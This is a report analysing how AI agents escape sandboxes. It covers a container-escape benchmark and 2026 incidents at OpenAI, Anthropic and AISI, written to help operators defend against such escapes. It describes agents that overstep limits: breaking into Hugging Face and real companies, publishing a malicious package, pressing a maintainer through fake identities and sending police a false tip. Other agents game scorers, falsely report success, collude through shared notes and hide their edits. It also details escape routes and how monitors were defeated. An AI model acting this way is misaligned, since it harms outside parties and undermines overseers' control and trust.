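Each trial runs in a virtual machine that holds a container and, outside the container, a file with a secret string. The agent gets a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and has to retrieve the string. It knows that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness the researchers have planted. The prompt presents the task as authorised security research and permits anything needed to complete it. A trial succeeds only if the agent submits the exact string.

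The harness runs outside the virtual machine and passes commands into the container. An agent that breaks out of the container is therefore still inside the virtual machine, which has no known weaknesses and separates the agent from the researchers' computers. This setup gives less protection to outside systems, because the containers had internet access and an agent could contact those systems without escaping.

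The 18 tasks cover three layers, with four involving Kubernetes, eight the software that runs containers, and six the kernel. All the weaknesses were already public, and the researchers used prepared solutions to check that every task was solvable. A security expert rated each task by how long an experienced professional would need to solve it.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated time | Typical weakness |
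|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | An obvious misconfiguration, such as a container with full privileges |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | Excess permissions that allow a well-known technique |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A known flaw in runc or the kernel, or a less familiar privilege |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | A known Kubernetes flaw that takes several stages to exploit |
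| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | A known flaw that requires deep knowledge of the kernel or container software |

Two other experts rated the tasks independently. One gave the same rating as the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks and the other did on 10, and neither differed from the first by more than two levels. One of them rated both level 4 tasks as level 3, so the upper levels are approximate.

### Routes the researchers had not planned

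During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the file. Two of them used the virtual machine's default login rather than weaknesses in the container. Vagrant, the tool that created the virtual machines, sets up this well-known login, and the container could reach the virtual machine over the network. One model guessed the password, and another recalled that the matching private key was public and downloaded it. The researchers turned off password logins and had Vagrant generate a new key for each machine.

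In the other two cases, the model broke out through a kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the one the task was meant to test. Both tasks used old kernels with several known flaws. Marchand and colleagues switched off the vulnerable kernel feature in one task and removed a privilege from the container in the other.

The secret string proves that an agent reached the file, but it doesn't show how. The researchers found the shortcuts by reading the traces of successful runs and comparing each route with the intended one. The default login is the more worrying discovery for anyone who runs agents, because security specialists overlooked it in a system they built to study escapes.

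### The first results

In the first round, each model had five runs at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every completed run at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each escaped in 14 of 35 runs (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%).

The paper's text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, but its full results list two at level 5. Both were by Opus 4.5, on a task where the model had found one of the unintended kernel routes, which may be why the text leaves them out.

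The paper also gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. In the full results, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 runs, which is 49% of the 90 planned or 52% of the 84 that produced a result. It solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is 56%. The paper calls the 56% a share of runs, but compares it with the share of tasks that a later model solved at least once.

Averaged over all tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. In one task, successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an attempt needs a minimum length to succeed. In another, some runs succeeded early and others late, so several short attempts might do better than one long one. Failure on a small token budget is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is sound, especially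 since many runs cost only about a dollar.

Some runs included a hint that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, hints greatly sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so finding the weakness was probably the main obstacle early in a run. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent could include a similar hint if they know which sandbox it runs in.

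A model can also score low because it refuses to attack. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs also contained refusal language, often with a request for proof of authorisation, and in 92% of its failed runs it stopped before its budget ran out. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2 might do considerably better if an attacker could get it to continue.

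### Mythos Preview and newer models

Soon after publication, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. The table shows the share of completed runs that succeeded. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had the original budget.

| Level | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
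| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 69% | 71% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 49% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 84% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. The two Kubernetes tasks at level 4 were its hardest, with three successes in ten runs, and no other model in the table solved either. The improvement since Opus 4.5 comes from both better models and a larger budget, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

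Marchand and colleagues consider the public benchmark saturated, so it would be of little use for measuring later models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June, improved modestly on cybersecurity benchmarks, but those results are only indirect evidence of how well it can escape a sandbox.

*AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article sponsored by the security company Escape, describes a more direct test of newer models. Escape put four Claude models in 11 containers and told them to read a file on the host. Nine containers were misconfigured, one was hardened, and the last was the same hardened container under gVisor.

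Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 all escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model per token, escaped from five of the first eight, at a cost of less than 30 cents each. Its total cost was still more than twice Sonnet 5's. No model escaped from either hardened container.

The hardened containers provide a comparison that SandboxEscapeBench lacks, since every container in that benchmark has a planted weakness. The result is encouraging, but 63 runs across 11 containers is only about six runs per container, each with a budget of $2. An agent with a 10% chance of escaping on each run would fail all six about half the time.

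### How failed runs ended

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures on SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox had stopped responding to commands. The same was true of 65% of Opus 4.6's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The agents had caused these crashes by running destructive exploits. About a quarter of the crashes took down the whole virtual machine, and the rest disabled the container or the software that managed it. Some agents then guessed at the string or tried to tell the researchers that the sandbox was broken.

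Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because the agent has not retrieved the string. They add that in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. The rule is reasonable for measuring completed escapes, but it understates the models' ability. An exploit that crashes the kernel may have needed only a small correction to work, and the crash stops the agent from using the rest of its budget. In Mythos Preview's failures, the crash typically came about 16% of the way through the run. Success on the harder tasks levelled off as budgets grew, largely because of crashes, so it is unclear whether the models had reached their limit.

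A crash can also be harmful. In the benchmark, the kernel belonged to a disposable virtual machine, but on an ordinary Linux host a similar exploit could stop the host and everything running on it. A crash also may not end the attack, because the agent gets another try if the harness automatically replaces the broken sandbox.

Some weaker models reported success when they had failed. A Claude model reviewed one run per task for each of the first nine models. It found false claims of success in 87% of DeepSeek-R1's failures, 67% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 31% of GPT-5.2's, but none in GPT-5's or Opus 4.5's. Each percentage is based on at most 18 runs. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run, and 94 in one case. Without the exact-match check, it would have appeared to escape from most of the sandboxes, but its real success rate was 16%.

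### What repeated attempts add

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance of at least one escape grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A company that runs thousands of agents a day could reach 1,000 attempts quickly if its agents often probed their sandboxes.

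Real escape attempts are not independent. Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 is misconfigured, and an agent always escapes from a misconfigured sandbox and never from a sound one. The average chance of escape per attempt is 0.1%. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts in the same sandbox, the chance of at least one escape is also 0.1%, because every attempt has the same result as the first. If it makes each attempt in a separately configured sandbox, the chance is about 63%.

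Opus 4.5 solved 56% of the tasks at least once in five tries. It would have solved roughly 97% if every try had the same independent chance of success, about 50%. The actual figure was lower because it succeeded on every completed try in eight tasks and on none in eight others. Repetition helped Mythos Preview more, because its results varied from try to try on six tasks, including one that it solved only once in five.

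One escape attempt can also help later ones. An earlier run may leave notes or credentials in a shared service, as happened at OpenAI, so a later run can continue where the earlier one stopped. If every sandbox is a copy of the same image, an exploit that works in one will probably work in all of them. Restarting a crashed sandbox automatically is therefore risky, and somebody should first find out what the agent was doing when it crashed.

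### What the benchmark leaves out

The researchers planted a weakness in every container, so the success rates don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained one. The numbered vulnerabilities date from 2016 to 2024 and have public exploits, so models may partly be recalling solutions from their training data. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed vulnerability. This is largely a result of the test's design, so it is little evidence of whether a model could find a new one.

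The benchmark excludes escapes from virtual machines, but AI has already contributed to research on them. Help Net Security describes a roughly nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw that Tencent researchers found with help from Corvus AI, the company's system of agents for finding such bugs. In one type of set-up, the flaw allows a virtual machine to write into the host program that runs it. Corvus AI did not break out of anything itself.

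Escape was also the assigned goal, so the results measure ability, not how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, studied that tendency at Anthropic. They gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the measured rate by up to 96%.

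Nobody monitored the agents in SandboxEscapeBench, so they had no need to hide what they were doing. An alert operator might have stopped some of them, particularly in long runs. But the agents had only a shell and a way to submit answers, and they might have done better with web search or memory of earlier attempts.

Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Their results support this mainly because the planted misconfigurations resemble those in real developer tools, and a developer may not know that a container has one. Correct configuration and timely updates would remove every weakness in the benchmark, but not undiscovered flaws.

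### The virtual-machine escape reported in July 2026

One July 2026 report that appeared to describe an agent using such an undiscovered flaw was about a flaw that had already been fixed in the Linux kernel in mid-June. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* said that Claude Cowork could leave a virtual machine on a Mac through a "zero-day", a flaw for which no fix exists yet, although the same article notes the June fix. SC Media UK took the story from TechRadar, which was reporting Accomplish AI's findings, the Mac case described in the previous section.

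The agent reached the Mac's files through the shared directory, so it also did not break the hardware separation between the virtual machine and the Mac. According to Techzine, it could read and change files outside its assigned folder.

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI said that the researchers had connected a folder, sent one short message and watched the agent escape. The company estimated that roughly 500,000 Mac users were at risk, according to The Next Web. The demonstration shows that Cowork's set-up allowed an escape, but it does not show that the agent would have attempted one during ordinary work. Updating the kernel inside the virtual machine would have blocked this route. Sharing only the chosen folder would have kept the rest of the Mac's files out of reach even without the update.

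## What happened when agents left their test environments?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws to get out. In most of the other cases, the agents used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake or opened on purpose.

| Case | Internet access the operator intended | How the agents reached outside systems | Most serious results |
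|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | None in the affected tests, apart from packages through a shared service | Flaws in the shared service | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| Anthropic, four incidents | None | A misconfiguration had left the internet open | Took data from real companies and published a malicious package |
| AISI, July | Open access | Used the access they had | Tried to get malicious code into an open-source project |
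| Anthropic, October report | Live websites, with some restrictions | Worked around restrictions or did things nobody had ruled out | Ran commands on an outside server and sent police a false tip |

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The containers in OpenAI's affected tests had no direct internet access, but the shared package service, Artifactory, did, because it downloaded packages from public registries. An agent that could get Artifactory to fetch other addresses could therefore reach the internet through it.

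| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the service during training, and began leaving notes there | |
| 26 May | Had reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw some notes and some of the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff let the run continue |
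| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | Discovered the takeover on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | Got an alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

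The hacking test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI, the staff who investigated the 27 June alert traced it to this test. They also found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. For the next eight days, agents kept control of the service and ran their own code on it.

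On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the problems that responders had found. It withdrew the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests that agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But agents could still contact the service, and it still had an internet connection, so they needed only one more flaw to reach the internet through it. They found one less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised that the messages between agents were significant.

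Agents also broke out of their sandboxes. On 9 July, two of them separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their test environment. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet, so it connected through the package service instead.

From there, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and combined them with flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. They ran commands on 41 production workers, the processes that handle those datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

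OpenAI was also slow to respond to the 19 July alert, compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and used a recently published kernel flaw to take over the machine that hosted the package service.

### Impossible tasks and the search for a way round them

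ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but others cannot be solved as intended. ExploitGym estimates that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks. That is more than the share OpenAI found unsolved, possibly because models solved some of these tasks another way.

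The effects of task difficulty and running time are hard to separate. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion, and an agent with an impossible task keeps searching until its budget runs out. Both findings suggest that agents turned to their surroundings after failing at the task.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' motives in more detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent,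 and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and The Decoder describe the agents' aim as finding or stealing solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string that each task required. They did not just submit the string, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained by improper means. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show them how to pass this check.

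The independent account is probably more accurate about the attack itself, because it traces messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get credit for tasks they could not complete. Most of the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

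The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the earlier training runs or the later takeover of OpenAI's systems, and its terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They could not question the main research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

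### Repairs and controls that fail together

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outgoing network access from the research containers and moved every run into a microVM. It later removed the package service from that environment. In the longer term, it plans to bar high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and to put one network filter at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster of machines.

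OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though that judgment was made with hindsight. The June alert shows that a warning may not be enough, so the new rule for responders may matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

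OpenAI's report recommends several controls that are independent of one another. If two controls each fail in 1% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.01% of attacks, or one in 10,000. But if half of each control's failures come from a flaw in one service that both rely on, both fail in slightly more than 0.5% of attacks, or about one in 200. The second control then cuts the risk by about half instead of by 99%.

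Before the incident, OpenAI had containers, network rules and monitoring, but these layers were not fully independent. The network rules trusted the package service, so a flaw in that service was enough to defeat them. The monitoring tool's credentials were in the secrets store that agents could read once they had taken over nearby systems. Patching the service on 5 July fixed individual flaws but left these dependencies in place.

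Real attacks are also less random than the arithmetic requires, because an agent can keep working on one control until it fails and then start on the next. Checking whether a single flaw or stolen credential would defeat both controls is therefore more useful than estimating a failure rate for each. For example, a firewall on a separate machine is a useful backup for a sandbox only if nothing the sandbox can reach has permission to change the firewall's rules.

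A monitor's judgment can also depend on the watched model's account of its situation. Claude Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated also misled the Anthropic monitor that read the model's reasoning.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The four incidents that Anthropic found in its stored traces all came from exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional organisation and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on, and neither noticed until Anthropic searched the traces.

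Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. The model needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to enter a live database.

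An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's web application. It stopped when it concluded the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, the models acted reasonably on false information they had been given about their surroundings. The company was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

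By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The change rests largely on reruns of Mythos 5's conversation with small changes to what it saw:

- At the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as often as before.
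- When a message stated outright that the server was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three further turns since.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the July account. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. The newest model also continued its attack in most reruns, which weakens the good news about it. The September account is better supported, though Anthropic did not study the fourth incident in the same depth. The operational failure remains part of the explanation, and Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened without internet access.

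Anthropic's fixes address both explanations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks outside testers who run models with reduced safeguards to keep the sandbox offline by default and to check this before every test. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that the task is solvable. It recommends that prompts give instructions about the internet, such as not to use it, instead of claiming that there is no access. An instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, but a false claim that there is none may lead the model to misread everything it finds.

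In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. METR was to have access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees permitted to share confidential information.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

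In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Scientific American reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence of harm. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

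No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox worked as AISI had set it up, but it was not set up to protect anyone on the internet. A general security monitor detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so a monitor built for the exercise might have caught it days earlier.

A mistake in some prompts had led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the intended limits. This resembles ExploitGym's impossible tasks, but the mistake does not fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had also never listed what the agents must not do online. Out-Law, a legal news service, includes this omission among five possible factors in AISI's technical report.

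AISI later tested whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most marked in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat such actions as evidence of a problem with the model even if it reasoned that the situation was a test.

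AISI was investigating its own incident, so this was not an outside review of its security. But it had no stake in defending Anthropic's model, and its results match Anthropic's September findings. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident.

### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four groups of less serious cases from the company's evaluations and its own use of Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the actions had minimal effects.

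The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the page's form to send the police an invented tip about a possible sighting.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal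 evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Haiku 4.5 had a feasible task and had not been asked to hack anything, but its instructions had a gap, as lists of forbidden commands usually do. A sandbox that let the model read pages but blocked form submissions would have prevented it from sending the tip.

### Security failings, stronger models or faulty training

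Outside organizations have confirmed the main events, although Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew about it, GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its rules, and the Philadelphia police had the false tip. Independent reviews of the details would still be useful because the companies benefit from an impressive account of their models' abilities.

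Familiar security failings explain much of what happened. A security reviewer would worry about a shared login, an unchecked network setting, an alert that did not stop a run and an open connection without dedicated monitoring, even if no AI were involved. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and should not have had internet access. Even OpenAI's agents, which were far more inventive, would have had a much harder time if staff had stopped the run on 27 June or disconnected the package service on 5 July.

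More capable agents could do more with those failings. OpenAI's agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in the package service, so keeping its software up to date would not have been enough. They also worked in parallel and shared what they learned, so hundreds of agents could use a weakness that one had found. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

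Neither explanation accounts for why the agents kept going after recognising that they were outside their limits. The evidence points to training, though less conclusively. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that prohibited probing had increased during one of them. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a reward. Rewards like this, repeated over many tasks, teach a model to look for unintended routes whenever the intended one is missing.

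Anthropic's results are more mixed. During a month-long review in the spring, it found problems in over 10% of its training environments. A version of Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained in faulty environments attacked a simulated company. But Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common during training.

Comparisons between models also suggest that training matters. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models may have been better at recognising a simulation, since they took harmful actions only after saying they were in one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether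 better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

The security failings deserve a sandbox operator's attention first, because the operator can fix them without knowing why a model misbehaves. In its October account, AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Training becomes more important where an agent needs real access to do its job, because no network rule can block every harmful use of that access.

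### What the tests imply for ordinary coding

Most of the serious incidents happened in hacking tests. The operators had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, and the models had instructions to attack something. Some models also had reasoning budgets far beyond those in commercial products, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. The frequency of attacks in these tests is therefore a poor guide to how often a coding agent would attack an outside system while repairing a database.

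When OpenAI tested models with their normal set-up, the system prompt and harness from Codex, their tendency to compromise systems outside the ExploitGym task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The model that reviews risky actions in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI tested. Anthropic found that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents, and that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.

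These results are encouraging, but the OpenAI figures are preliminary, and the first is only a relative reduction. If one run in ten had led to an attack before, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 1,000, and a company with 10,000 runs a week could still expect about ten attacks a week. A company that builds its own harness may not get the same reduction, because it may lack the product's system prompt and action reviewer.

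Some early signs came from ordinary work. The two OpenAI agents that first misused the package service in May were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing file. Both were in training, but coding agents often encounter missing files and broken links. In these cases, the agents next tried the nearest shared service.

The payments repair could produce the same situation if one customer's currency is not recorded anywhere the agent can look. The developer can make the agent less likely to search elsewhere by checking that the test database contains what the task needs, and by telling the agent to stop and report if anything is missing. The instruction should name the systems the agent may use. Mythos 5 often ignored a similar reminder three turns later, so the network rules should enforce the same limits. The harness also needs to accept "not possible" as a valid result, because an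 agent that cannot end an impossible task may keep looking for ways to finish it.
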